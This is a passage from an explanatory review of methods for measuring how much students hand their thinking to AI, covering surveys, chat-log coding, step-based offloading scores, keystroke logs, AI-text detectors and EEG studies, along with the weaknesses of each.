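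A one-off survey can't show whether AI use or weaker critical thinking came first, even if its figures are perfect. Gerlich would have found the same pattern if AI weakened people's critical thinking, if people who seldom check sources took to AI more readily, or if something else, such as age, affected both. Mediation analysis doesn't solve this, because the researcher has to assume the order of events beforehand. Kong, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *From cognitive need to problematic use*, assume the opposite order, from students' need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking) to problematic AI use, though the two accounts could both be true.

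If researchers survey the same students several times and measure both AI use and thinking each time, they can see whether a change in one tends to come before a change in the other.

### Why students' answers can mislead

People tend to describe themselves as they would like others to see them, a tendency called social desirability bias. This may explain why students in the Dartmouth survey said they cut corners less than their peers. A student who puts her name on a dependence scale for her teacher also has a reason to play down her AI use.

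*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun et al., 2026) cites large surveys in which high school students report using AI dishonestly at rates little different from those before ChatGPT. But it also cites surveys designed to reduce social desirability bias, which find that 20% to 34% of college-level students have used AI to cheat.

One way to reduce the bias is a list experiment, in which researchers randomly split students into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have studied in a café", and each student reports only how many are true of her. The second group does the same with those four statements plus "I have used AI to cheat". If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, about 30% of students have cheated. Unless a student reports that all five statements are true, nobody can tell that she has cheated, so it is easier to be honest.

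This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If students' counts have a standard deviation of about one, a list experiment with 1,000 students has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so a single school would learn very little from running one.

The two kinds of survey measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much students lie. The direct surveys track change over time among high school students, while the 20% to 34% figure describes how common cheating is among college students, and Rismanchian and colleagues note that it is unclear whether those students cheated once or repeatedly. Still, there are other reasons to doubt that little has changed. For example, Rismanchian and colleagues' own records of how long students spend on maths problems show a large shift after ChatGPT's release.

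Honest students can also give misleading answers because they disagree about what the words mean. One item in the AI Dependence Scale is about whether a student relies "excessively" on ready-made answers from AI. A conscientious student who looked up two solutions last month may agree with it, while a classmate who pastes in every question may disagree because that seems normal. Rismanchian and colleagues add that students lack a shared vocabulary for the many ways they now use AI.

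Students may also not know how much of their thinking they handed over to AI. If Nadia has never planned an essay herself, a chatbot's outline may seem like minor help because she doesn't know how much thinking goes into one. Alam makes the related point about PAUSE that people whose critical thinking has weakened may also have become worse at noticing it. General questions are even harder to answer accurately, because students have to average over months of work in different subjects. If Nadia does her history alone but has AI do all her physics, there is no correct answer to whether she "habitually" lets it think for her.

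Some items presuppose harm, such as "After using AI, my ability to independently analyze and solve problems has declined" in the AI Dependence Scale. To answer this accurately, a student would have to know how good she was at this before using AI, how good she is now, and whether AI caused the difference, which researchers struggle to establish even with control groups.

Such items can also make a scale's results circular. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.46 between dependence and students' confidence in their academic abilities, and took it as evidence that the scale is valid. But one of their items, "I feel inadequate in my studies without the support of AI", is close to a question about confidence, so some of the correlation probably comes from asking nearly the same thing twice.

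Finally, some people tend to agree with whatever they read. Agreement always raises the score on Chang's scale, so a student who agrees with every item scores as a heavy offloader. Doing the same on a dependence questionnaire also strengthens the correlation between the two. Alam counters this by reverse-scoring about a third of the items, so that agreeing with "I check it against an independent source" lowers the score.

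### Choosing a questionnaire

Questionnaires are most useful for learning things that only students know, such as why they turned to AI, whether they understood the rules, how confident they feel and what they do on their phones at home. They can also show how groups differ or change over time, as long as the questions stay the same and the answers are anonymous. They are a poor way to find out whether a particular student skipped the work on an assignment, because the student can easily deny it.

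A school reviewing its AI policy should ask students how often they used AI for specific tasks over a recent period. "Did AI write any sentences in your last history essay?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Do you rely on AI?" To find out how common cheating is, the school would do better to join a large study that uses indirect questioning than to ask its own students directly.

In studies of delegation, Chang's scale is suited for measuring the total amount students delegate, Jiang and Chen's for the level of thinking involved, and Zhu and colleagues' for who directs it. Researchers working with younger pupils, or outside China, should first repeat the confirmatory factor analysis on their own students. The Metacognitive Laziness Scale suits research on motivation, though 144 students from one university are too few to establish a typical score.

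A counsellor might use the AI Dependence Scale to start a conversation with a student who says she can't stop using AI. Her answers to individual items then matter more than her total score. Wu and colleagues class an average rating of 3.5 or more as high dependence, but they chose that cut-off for ease of interpretation and didn't derive it from students known to have a problem. PAUSE suits an adult student who is curious about her own habits and keeps the result to herself.

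For a single assignment, a teacher can write better questions than those in any of these scales, because she knows what the target work was. After collecting the essays, Nadia's teacher could hand out an anonymous slip with two questions: "Who first spotted the main difference between the letter and the diary, you or AI?" and "Who wrote the first draft of your conclusion?"

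## Reading students' conversations with AI

Teachers and researchers can read students' actual requests in chat logs, so they don't have to rely on what students remember or are willing to admit. Someone still has to work out what a request like "compare both texts" means, though, and one class can easily send several hundred prompts for a single assignment.

Researchers who study logs take some or all of these steps:

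1. Collect the logs, with the students' consent.
2. Choose a unit to study, usually the single prompt or the whole conversation.
3. Code each unit, which means assigning it to a category according to who does the work and on which part of the task.
4. Have a second coder judge some of the units independently, and measure how often the two agree.
5. Compare each log with the work the student handed in.

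Kontorovich and Wallach took all five steps in their study of linear algebra homework. Their most important finding came from the fifth step, which they note is rare in research on prompts.

### Collecting the logs

Kontorovich and Wallach studied a first-year course at a teacher education college in Israel, where the teacher encouraged students to use AI. Three homework assignments each included a problem to solve with a chatbot. Students chose the chatbot, usually ChatGPT, and handed in screenshots of the whole conversation along with their solution. Everyone did this as coursework, but the researchers analysed only the logs of the 23 students who agreed to take part, and refusing had no effect on grades. If refusing could affect grades, students may feel unable to say no to the person who marks their work.

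Poquet and colleagues instead brought their 97 students into a lab, paid them 20 euros each, and gave them a page built for the study, with a chatbot beside a writing pad. This let the researchers record every prompt and make sure nobody used another tool, but students may write differently for 20 euros than they do for a grade.

Researchers can also ask students to share conversations they had with AI for their own purposes. In *Learning to Live with AI*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,536 ChatGPT messages that 36 undergraduates sent over an academic year, an average of nearly 300 each. Logs like these come closest to ordinary behaviour, but they are also the most private. The study lists "emotional companion" as one of five kinds of use, so a school that asks for a student's full history may receive conversations about a break-up as well as homework. A teacher judging one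 assignment needs only the conversations about it.

### Counting prompts or conversations

How common a behavior appears can depend on whether researchers count prompts or conversations. In Kontorovich and Wallach's study, 26% of the 429 prompts asked the AI to solve a problem, but 70% of the 59 conversations contained at least one such prompt. A student needs to ask only once to get a solution, so these requests can be a small share of prompts even when most conversations include one.

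The same caution applies to a reassuring figure from another analysis of student logs. PsyPost reports that only 18.6% of 290 prompts asked ChatGPT to write text from scratch. If a student asks nine questions about sentence length and tone and then has the chatbot write her conclusion, only a tenth of her prompts ask for new text, even though she has skipped the hardest paragraph in the essay.

Nadia's teacher can better find out whether AI wrote any of the essay by analyzing the whole conversation, and which parts Nadia handed over by analyzing individual prompts. Kontorovich and Wallach coded the prompts first and then described each conversation by its mix of prompts, which allows a teacher to answer both questions.

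### Coding who does the work

Kontorovich and Wallach sorted the prompts into five types, each of which divides the mathematics differently between student and AI.

| Type of prompt | What the student does | What the AI does | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Solve this problem" | Passes on the question | Solves it | 111 (26%) |
| "Explain this term" | Identifies what is unclear | Explains it | 186 (43%) |
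| "Is my idea correct?" | Proposes an idea or solution | Judges it | 118 (28%) |
| "Continue my idea" | Starts a solution | Completes it | 10 (2%) |
| "Your math is incorrect" | Judges the AI's mathematics | Has offered a solution | 4 (1%) |

Coders have to use judgement even with simple categories. A student the study calls Hanna was working on whether any square matrix can be split into a sum of two special kinds of matrix. One of her prompts could be read as asking what splitting a matrix means, or as asking for a matrix that can't be split. Because such a matrix would have disproved the claim in her homework, the researchers coded the prompt as "Solve this problem". The same words might have counted as a request for an explanation in a different assignment, so coders need the assignment sheet.

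Poquet and colleagues coded each of their 564 prompts on two dimensions. A prompt was active if the student directed the work in some way and passive if she left it entirely to the AI. It was local if it concerned a word, sentence or paragraph, and global if it concerned a whole text or the whole essay. "Write me a 300-word synthesis" is passive and global, while asking what an assumption in one of the texts means is active and local.

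The threshold for counting a prompt as "active" is low. "Move last paragraph to the beginning" counts because the student specified what to do, although she could have sent it without thinking much about the paragraph. A high share of active prompts is evidence that a student was directing the AI, but not that she was thinking hard about the subject.

Coders can also mistakenly credit the student with the AI's work. *From Dialogue to Task* (2026) warns that an elaborate AI reply can make a conversation look intellectually demanding when the student contributed very little. The paper raises a similar problem with ready-made prompts, which students can send without having thought of the question. For one of Kontorovich and Wallach's three assignments, students received a list of recommended prompts, such as asking the AI to break the problem into simpler parts. The conversations for that assignment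 were the longest and most varied, and some of the variety may have come from the list.

Another approach is to code how advanced each request is. *Patterns of Student Cognitive Offloading to AI in Higher Education* describes using AI to sort 3,047 ChatGPT messages from 46 undergraduates by level of Bloom's taxonomy. The largest share, 27%, was at the "Analyse" level, which the researchers take as a sign that students routinely outsource complex thinking. But the level of a request doesn't show how much of the thinking the student did. The researchers then hand-coded 1,140 messages from 16 of the students for no, light or heavy offloading, which is closer to what a teacher wants to know. Heavy offloading was concentrated in requests to create something.

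### Checking that coders agree

If two people read the same prompts and often disagree, the categories are too vague to support any conclusion. The percentage of prompts on which they agree is a flattering measure, because they would agree on some by luck. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of units on which the coders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

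After Wallach led the first round of coding, Kontorovich independently coded about 40% of the material. They agreed on 87% of the prompts (κ = 0.81) and on 85% of their comparisons between a log and the submitted solution (κ = 0.70). The second kappa is lower, although the percentages are almost the same, because two-thirds of the submissions fell into one category. Two coders who both use a category that often will agree about half the time by chance, which gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

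Agreement was more moderate in Poquet and colleagues' study, which compared one expert's codes with the majority vote of three AI agents given the same instructions. Kappa was 0.64 for active versus passive and 0.61 for local versus global. If about four-fifths of prompts are passive, a kappa of 0.64 means the expert and the AI disagreed on roughly one prompt in nine.

Errors of that size matter little for an average over hundreds of prompts but a great deal for one student. If she sent only three prompts, recoding one changes her share of active prompts by 33 percentage points.

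Good agreement also doesn't guarantee validity, since two coders can misread a student's intention in the same way.

### What the finished work leaves out

Kontorovich and Wallach compared each of the 59 conversations with the solution students submitted afterward. In 53 cases, students submitted the AI's answer unchanged (14) or with minor revisions (39), such as rephrasing it or repairing formulas that the right-to-left Hebrew layout had scrambled. They changed the mathematics in only two cases and discarded the AI's answer in four.

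The logs don't support the conclusion that nearly all these students had let the AI do their thinking, though a teacher who saw only the submissions might think so.

| What the student mainly asked for | Conversations | Submissions close to the AI's text |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 17 | 16 |
| Explanations, checks of her own ideas, or both | 30 | 27 |
| A mixture that included solutions | 12 | 10 |

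Students who had mostly asked for explanations or tested their own ideas submitted AI-like text almost as often as those who had mostly asked for answers. One student, Hanna, asked the chatbot to explain a term, asked about another unclear term in its reply, and then asked it to check a conjecture of her own. She then asked for the solution and handed in something very similar, which showed none of her earlier work.

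The 53 close submissions show that the students left nearly all the writing to the AI. First-year mathematics courses are usually meant to give students practice in writing proofs, so Hanna did only some of the intended work. But the AI-written text doesn't show that she did no thinking beforehand, since only 16 of the 53 submissions followed a conversation that consisted mainly of requests for solutions.

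Exact copying was a better clue. Of the 14 unchanged submissions, nine followed conversations led by requests for solutions, compared with seven of the 39 that students had lightly revised. But the numbers are small, and a student who knows her teacher looks for exact copies can change a few words.

The researchers also caution against assuming that a better conversation causes a student to revise more. Students who already understood the mathematics may have been more ready both to try out ideas and to rework the answer. *Coordination Regimes in Student–GenAI Interaction* offers some evidence that prior ability doesn't fully explain how students engage. In that study, groups of students still differed in "cognitive presence", roughly how far they worked towards understanding in the conversation, after the researchers adjusted for earlier grades.

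Departing from the AI's answer isn't a sign of good mathematics either. Two students were clearly thinking for themselves, but one of them adapted a chatbot's method to try to disprove a true claim about splitting matrices. The other ignored a chatbot that wrongly called such a split impossible, and tried to prove that it can be done.

### The same student on a different assignment

Fifteen students completed all three of Kontorovich and Wallach's assignments, and ten changed their most common type of prompt between assignments. Some mainly asked for explanations in the first two assignments and for solutions in the last. Of the five who didn't change, two mainly asked for solutions, two for explanations and one for checks.

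Some of this variation probably came from the assignments. Requests to check an idea fell from 33% of prompts in the first assignment to 13% in the third, which gave students a finished proof to explain and so left them few ideas of their own to test. But all the students did the assignments in the same order, and the topics differed, so the researchers can't tell how much of the variation was due to task design. Karidi, Amir and Roll analyzed a much larger set of more than 15,000 interactions between AI and 821 students in six university courses. Their paper, *How Do Students Really Use Generative AI While Learning?*, also reports recurring patterns that differ between learning contexts.

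A teacher who reads one log therefore learns only how the student used AI for that piece of work. Nadia may paste in her history question the night before the deadline and still argue carefully with the chatbot about her physics.

### How much students use AI and what they use it for

Counting prompts is far easier than coding them, so a school might hope that the count is good enough. Poquet and colleagues tested this by sorting the same 97 students twice with k-means clustering, which divides people into a chosen number of groups so that each person is as close as possible to their group's average. One sorting used the number of prompts and the other used what the prompts contained. Both also used the students' scores on a short test of prior knowledge.

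Sorting students by how much they used the AI gave four groups. The 51 students in the lightest-using group sent an average of 2.4 prompts and wrote 80% of their essays themselves. The seven heaviest users averaged 25 prompts and wrote 2%. The number of prompts was therefore a fair guide to how much of the text came from the AI. But it revealed almost nothing about who was directing the work, because passive prompts made up 72% to 84% of the total in every group, with no significant difference between groups.

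Sorting by content gave five groups, including one for the 12 students who never used the chatbot.

| Group | Students | Average prompts | Active prompts | Essay written by the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full offloading | 41 | 5.5 | 4% | 61% |
| Comprehension offloading | 15 | 8.9 | 12% | 58% |
| Strategic offloading | 12 | 12.9 | 36% | 24% |
| Clarifying | 17 | 2.9 | 81% | 91% |
| Non-users | 12 | 0 | – | 100% |

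The "full offloaders" mostly asked the AI to work on whole texts, without telling it how. The "comprehension offloaders" relied heavily on summaries and had the AI find information they could have looked for in the texts. The "clarifiers" mainly asked what words and concepts meant. The "strategic" group told the AI how to organise the essay and what to write, and kept adjusting the result.

A teacher who ranked these students by how much of their text came from AI would put the strategic group last, even though this group directed a far larger share of its prompts than the full offloaders did.

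The strategic group left most of the writing to the AI, so they may not have done more of the target work. The full offloaders' 61% may also be too high. The researchers attributed text to the AI when more than half of the text's snippets shared five consecutive words with the AI's replies, so a student who reworded an AI summary could count as its author.

The study also doesn't establish who learned more, because Poquet and colleagues didn't measure learning. Students' own ratings of mental demand and effort didn't differ significantly between the groups. The groups also overlap. The division into five groups scored 0.42 on a scale where 1 means the groups are completely distinct and 0 means they overlap. A student near the edge of one group could easily belong to the next.

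In the two main log studies, longer conversations went with more student involvement in linear algebra but less in essay writing. Linear algebra conversations led by requests for solutions had a median of 4.5 prompts, against 8.5 for those led by checking. When students asked only for solutions, the median was two. In the essay study, the students with the longest conversations wrote almost nothing themselves. The difference is probably because a chatbot can solve a homework problem in one reply, whereas students often build an essay piece by piece. A limit of five prompts would have cut short many of the better mathematics conversations, but would not have affected most of those in which students asked only for solutions.

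Counts can also mislead within a single course. *From Dialogue to Task* points out that they can't distinguish a student who keeps asking for the answer from one who sends a short message after careful reasoning.

### Thinking between the prompts

A log records what a student typed, but she may have done much of her thinking before or after typing it. According to Kontorovich and Wallach, a student might type the same request to explain a term because she noticed that something was unclear, because she was following the teacher's instructions, or because she wanted text to submit.

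Students' doubts are also easy to miss. Students used only four of the 429 prompts to tell the AI that its mathematics was wrong. The researchers think students often expressed doubt by asking for clarification instead. If so, counting only outright rejections would underestimate how often students judged the answers.

The time between prompts is limited evidence of what a student was doing. In the essay study, the strategic group typically sent a prompt about every minute and the clarifiers about every five minutes. A student could have spent those five minutes reading a page closely or taking a break.

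One solution is to go through the log with the student. *How to Design Around Cognitive Offloading* (Hardman, 2026) summarises a study in which Yiran Cui and colleagues asked 24 university students to explain the reasoning behind each of the 688 messages they had sent in 120 real conversations with AI. The researchers then coded each message for the kind of thinking it showed. They found neither of the two highest kinds, judging the quality of ideas and building on them, in the 127 messages where students used AI to replace their own thinking.

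That result is less striking because it is partly a matter of definition. If researchers classify a message as replacing thought because the student wasn't thinking, they will find little thought in it. The effect of circumstances is more informative. When students were working to deadlines and grades, 64.6% of their AI use replaced their own thinking, compared with 5.3% when they were exploring something out of interest. The students may have wanted different things from AI in the two situations, but the gap fits the evidence that the same person uses it differently for different work.

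Hardman concludes from this and another study that most learners offload when left alone. Cui's figures only partly support this. The most collaborative way of working appeared in 7.5% of conversations, but students who used AI as an ordinary tool and kept control of the work also showed higher-order thinking. The 127 replacement messages make up 18% of all messages. They could appear in a larger share of conversations if students who want only an answer tend to stop once they have it.

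In interviews, students may forget why they sent a message or invent a respectable reason, as they might on a questionnaire. Having the log in front of them should at least make their answers more specific. Nadia's teacher could try this by picking two prompts from the log and asking Nadia what she wanted from each and what she did with the reply.

### Missing conversations and staged ones

A log from one chatbot leaves out everything the student did elsewhere. Students didn't direct the AI to a textbook or course materials in any of the 429 mathematics prompts, but they may well have consulted their notes or a classmate outside the chat. They could also have used a second chatbot. A log can therefore be good evidence that a student asked AI for an essay, but only weak evidence that she didn't.

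Students who expect a teacher to read their conversations with AI may also write with the teacher in mind. Kontorovich and Wallach's students knew they would have to hand theirs in. The researchers doubt that students simply staged the conversations to look studious, since 70% still included a request to solve a problem, but they can't rule out some curation. There was probably little of it, because the teacher had approved the use of AI. Students who expect a penalty have more reason to get the answer in one chat and then hold a thoughtful conversation in another. Kontorovich and Wallach's students were also training to be mathematics teachers, and may have been unusually interested in explanations.

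AI companies hold huge numbers of conversations that users didn't write for a teacher to read. The Manitoban (2025), a Canadian student newspaper, reports on an OpenAI study of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. OpenAI classified 27% of messages as work-related, and about 56% of those as "doing", meaning the user asked ChatGPT to perform a job task. Nearly three-quarters of the "doing" messages concerned writing, so requests to do work-related writing made up about 11% of all messages.

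OpenAI sells ChatGPT and has an interest in making it look useful, and it also chose the categories and decided what to publish. Even taken at face value, the figures don't measure how much substitution goes on in schools, because they cover users in general. A student who has ChatGPT draft a report might be skipping the target work, while an employee who makes the same request usually has no target work to skip. To find out whether the student skipped it, someone would need to know what the assignment was for and what she handed in, and a company's logs don't reliably include either.

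## Inferring skipped work from steps, keystrokes, text detectors and brain recordings

Researchers also look for signs of skipped work outside the chat log, in the steps a student takes on screen, how she types, the wording of her finished essay and her mental effort while she writes. All of this evidence is indirect, and some of it is easy to fake.

### Counting the steps that AI saved

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimate how much of a task someone handed to AI by comparing what she did with what she would have had to do alone. The calculation has four stages:

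1. Record her mouse, keyboard and screen while she works.
2. Have software divide the recording into steps, such as "write a paragraph" or "check a date". The number of steps is n.
3. Replace each AI-assisted step with the steps an average person would have needed without AI. The new total is m.
4. Work out the share of steps that AI saved:

Offloading Score = (m − n) / m

A score of 0 means that AI saved no steps, and a score near 1 means that it saved almost all of them.

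Suppose Nadia finishes her history essay in 8 steps and AI helps with 3 of them. Without AI, those 3 steps would have taken her 11, so the whole essay would have taken 5 + 11 = 16. Her score is (16 − 8) / 16 = 0.5.

She could get that score in very different ways:

| | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| Five steps without AI | Read the letter, read the diary, compare and judge them, plan the essay, write it | Read the letter, read the diary, write the essay, correct the grammar, format the footnotes |
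| Three steps with AI | Correct the grammar, format the footnotes, compile the bibliography | List the differences between the sources, judge which to trust, plan the essay |
| Steps those three would have taken without AI | 11 | 11 |
| Offloading Score | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In a history lesson, Essay A involves only legitimate assistance, while in Essay B Nadia has skipped the argument. Her teacher could tell them apart by counting only the target work. Essay A would then score 0. Essay B has six steps of target work and would have had 3 + 11 = 14 without AI, so it would score (14 − 6) / 14 = 0.57. Padmakumar and colleagues don't count target work separately, but they do label what kind of help people asked for, such as planning or execution, and whether they copied, adapted, challenged or rejected the answer.

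The score also depends on how finely the software divides the work. If it split each of Nadia's five unaided steps in two, n would be 13 and m would be 21, and her score would fall to 0.38 although she had done nothing differently. Every step also counts equally, so deciding which source to trust may count only as much as fixing a footnote.

The third stage uses a language model to guess the steps a user skipped. People who checked a sample of these steps rated over 85% as plausible. But the guesses assume an average user, and a beginner might have needed far more steps or been unable to do the work at all.

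### Testing the score on programmers

Padmakumar and colleagues tested the score on 40 experienced freelance programmers, not on students. Each had either one hour or four hours to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked, with half the programmers in each group. Earlier research found that people rely more on tools when they are rushed, so a good measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group.

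| Measure | One hour | Four hours | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offloading Score | 0.451 | 0.308 | 0.018 |
| Share of AI code retained | 0.152 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| Self-rated mental load | 3.63 | 3.56 | 0.881 |

A p-value of 0.018 means that if the time limit had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%, and only the Offloading Score showed a difference between the groups that met this threshold.

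This supports the score less than it appears to. The share of retained AI code was almost three times as high in the rushed group, and with more participants that difference might well have passed the 5% significance threshold. A simpler measure, the share of steps that involved AI, did pass it, at 16.4% in the rushed group and 9.7% in the other group (p = 0.03). Estimating the steps people would have taken without AI may therefore add little to counting the steps where they used it.

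The programmers also answered ten questions about how their own program worked. Those with higher Offloading Scores tended to understand it slightly less well (correlation −0.145). However, 11 people with moderate to high Offloading Scores still understood their code well. Five of them said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build, and one described planning the work back and forth with the AI.

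Leaving out these 11 strengthens the correlation to −0.44, but removing people who don't fit a trend makes it look stronger. These 11 are also the people a teacher would most want to know about, because they seem to have learned from AI while relying on it heavily. A high score is a reason to check what a student understood, but not proof that the student understood little.

### Keystrokes and version history

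Many schools already have a simpler record of how students work in Google Docs, which saves earlier versions of a document as a student writes. A browser extension called Draftback can replay them. In ASCD's *Grading Writing Just Got Weird*, a teacher describes requiring students to share editing access to the Google Doc for every major project and account for anything they paste in. The teacher also advises them to write all their drafts in that document. Keystroke loggers record more detail, down to each key press and its timing.

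The clearest sign of substitution in these records is a large block of text that appears all at once and then barely changes. Davalos and Zhang (*Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, 2026) tested whether software could recognise this pattern. They had records of real people writing and programming, some with AI suggestions. No public dataset showed people pasting in whole AI answers, so they simulated it. In the writing simulations, pasted text made up 90% to 98% of the document, and light editing followed.

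Davalos and Zhang's software caught nearly all the simulated pasting. It wrongly flagged only one of 1,447 real writing sessions and one of 219 real programming records. The researchers acknowledge that the study's design partly guaranteed this result, because they created the behaviour that the software detected. The real data came from crowdworkers and from programmers doing short lab-style tasks, so the error rate in actual coursework could be higher.

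Ordinary AI help was much harder to detect. Writers kept 93% of the characters that AI inserted, but the suggestions were short and came a few at a time, so these sessions looked much like those with little AI help. A student could let AI write most of her text, accepting one sentence after another, without leaving a suspicious record.

Students who did their own work can also leave a suspicious writing record. Davalos and Zhang point out that the same pattern appears when someone drafts in another program, works offline, pastes in a teacher's template or dictates. Dictation is a common accommodation for students who find typing difficult.

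A student can avoid the telltale block by reading the chatbot's answer on her phone and typing it out. Retyping also leaves traces, because people tend to pause and revise less when copying than when composing. Davalos and Zhang cite a study that used such differences to tell copied essays from original ones with 99% accuracy. But they warn that a student who paces her retyping carefully would escape any check based on timing alone.

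Mehta, Kumar and colleagues studied retyping directly in *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (2025). They disabled pasting and had participants answer questions alone, then with ChatGPT or a similar tool. 34 students copied the AI's answers word for word, and another 90 people, mostly students on a course about language models, reworded them.

| What students did with the AI's answer | Detector | AI-assisted typing missed | Honest typing wrongly flagged |
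|---|---|---|---|
| Copied it word for word | LightGBM | 4% | 12% |
| Reworded it | LightGBM | 16% | 26% |
| Reworded it | TypeNet | 18% | 17% |

These error rates are too high to justify accusing anyone, and the true rates may be higher. Everyone wrote alone first and with AI second, so the detectors may have partly learned to tell a first session from a second. They also worked badly on unfamiliar data. When Mehta and colleagues trained LightGBM on two older collections of typing and tested it on their own data, it missed 95% of the AI-assisted typing. Software that imitates a person's typing rhythm also evaded two of the three detectors until the researchers retrained them to recognise the imitation.

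Some programming courses already log keystrokes. *I never knew what Provena did* (2026) describes a 158-student course at an American university. The course banned AI for programming assignments and required a logging tool called Provena. Ten per cent of each homework grade depended on whether the tool had collected the logs. An instructor said the tool could reveal unnatural patterns, such as code typed from top to bottom with little editing. Nobody had yet evaluated how accurately it detected cheating, so the instructors didn't use it to confront students.

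Keystroke logs are safer for studying whole classes. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) uses them to check whether students in an introductory programming course used more AI once the rules allowed it. It counts any edit that adds more than two characters at once as a paste. Many such edits don't involve AI, but they matter less in a comparison between two years if they are about equally common in both.

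Even a perfect record of typing can't show where the ideas came from. If Nadia asks a chatbot which source to trust and then explains its reasons in her own words, she will pause and revise like any other writer, so her version history will look normal even though she never compared the sources herself.

### AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors analyze only the finished essay, checking for stylistic patterns that are more common in AI writing than in human writing. GPTZero, a widely used commercial detector, labels each text "AI written", "human" or "mixed", with a confidence level.

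The best commercial detectors now rarely flag wholly human essays. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested the detectors GPTZero and Pangram on applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Each applicant submitted at least five essays. The deadlines for the 2020 to 2022 admissions cycles fell before ChatGPT's release or one day after it, so nearly every essay flagged from those years must be a false positive.

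| Detector and label | Essays wrongly flagged, by year | Applicants with at least one essay wrongly flagged, by year |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI written", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI written" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Which labels a school counts as evidence of AI use matters more here than which detector it uses. If it counts "mixed", it will wrongly flag many more students, and each student's risk of being wrongly flagged grows with every essay she submits.

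Extra text in a file can also change a detector's result. When Isley and colleagues removed the essay questions, headers and formatting marks, the label changed on 2.7% of essays, mostly from AI to non-AI. A teacher who pastes in an essay with the assignment question still at the top may therefore get a false alarm.

The study can't show how much AI writing the detectors miss, because nobody knows which of the later applicants used AI. Isley and colleagues cite earlier research in which the miss rate was low for text written entirely by AI. But when Mehta and colleagues ran an older detector, DetectGPT, on long passages that students had copied from ChatGPT, it missed 96% of them.

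Teachers can't count on spotting AI writing themselves. Mehta and colleagues asked 44 students, researchers and faculty members to tell honest answers from AI-assisted ones, and they did little better than chance. Participants with more experience of AI weren't significantly better. Admissions staff in Isley and colleagues' study did somewhat better, but far worse than commercial detectors.

Earlier research found that detectors were more likely to flag text as AI-generated when the writer was using a second language. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of this among international applicants or those who had submitted English test scores. But these applicants wrote well enough to apply to a competitive graduate programme in English, so the result may not hold for a 14-year-old who has been learning English for two years.

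Second-language students could be at a disadvantage even if detectors made no mistakes. GPTZero's "AI written" label covers text that a person wrote and AI then rewrote. A classmate of Nadia's who is still learning English might have a chatbot rework her sentences. That is legitimate help in the history lesson, but the detector may correctly label her text "AI written".

Text detectors estimate whether a student or a chatbot wrote the words, which may not show who did the thinking. Hanna, the linear algebra student who tested her own conjecture before submitting a solution close to the chatbot's, might be flagged even though she did some of the mathematics. Nadia would probably pass if she wrote up a chatbot's argument in her own words.

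### Asking how hard students worked

Students can also rate their mental effort as soon as they finish a task. In *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, Georgiou (2025) randomly assigned people to write an argumentative text with or without ChatGPT, then gave them a questionnaire on their mental effort, attention, depth of processing and strategic thinking. The ChatGPT group scored significantly lower. Because assignment was random, the difference is unlikely to come from lazier students choosing AI.

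But harmless offloading, such as letting software format footnotes, also reduces effort, so effort ratings don't distinguish it from substitution unless researchers ask about each part of the task separately.

Effort ratings can also miss large differences in what people did. In the programmers' study, they were almost identical under both time limits, and they didn't distinguish Poquet and colleagues' groups of essay writers either. People may judge their effort against how much they expected the task to take, so a student who always uses AI might honestly say that she worked hard. Effort ratings are therefore most useful for comparing groups in randomised experiments, and a teacher can learn little from them about one student.

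### Recording the brain

Brain recordings seem to avoid the problems of self-report. The best-known example is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), an MIT Media Lab study that recorded the brain activity of 54 people with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures tiny voltage changes through electrodes on the scalp.

The participants, from universities around Boston, had 20 minutes to write each essay on questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They were divided into three groups of 18, which used ChatGPT, Google without AI answers, or no tools. Each person wrote three essays in separate sessions. In a fourth session, 18 people from the ChatGPT and no-tools groups swapped conditions and returned to a topic they had already written about.

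The researchers mainly measured connectivity, or how closely the signals at different electrodes are linked. It was strongest in people who used no tools, weaker in the Google group and weakest in the ChatGPT group. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes later. In the fourth session, ChatGPT users who switched to working without tools had weaker connectivity in some frequency bands than people who had worked without tools from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues suggested that relying on AI may build up a "cognitive debt".

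The fourth session attracted the most attention but provides the weakest evidence. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the neuroscientist Adam Green points out that only 18 people took part and that they were rewriting essays on familiar topics, which may use the brain differently. People who switched to ChatGPT in that session showed more connectivity, the opposite of what Green would have expected.

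Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, also criticise the rest of the study. They calculate that it needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With the more usual 80%, the same calculation still gives about 100. The original researchers also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without explaining clearly how they chose them or corrected for false positives. With that many tests, some differences will look significant by chance.

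The connectivity results are also hard to interpret. A "significant connection" in the study was a link that was stronger in one group than in another, so fewer connections didn't necessarily mean less brain activity. Stanković and colleagues find that, in one frequency band, the same kind of count is higher for the ChatGPT group than for the group without tools. Kosmyna herself told Scientific American that more connectivity isn't necessarily better, because it can mean deeper engagement but also inefficient thinking or overload.

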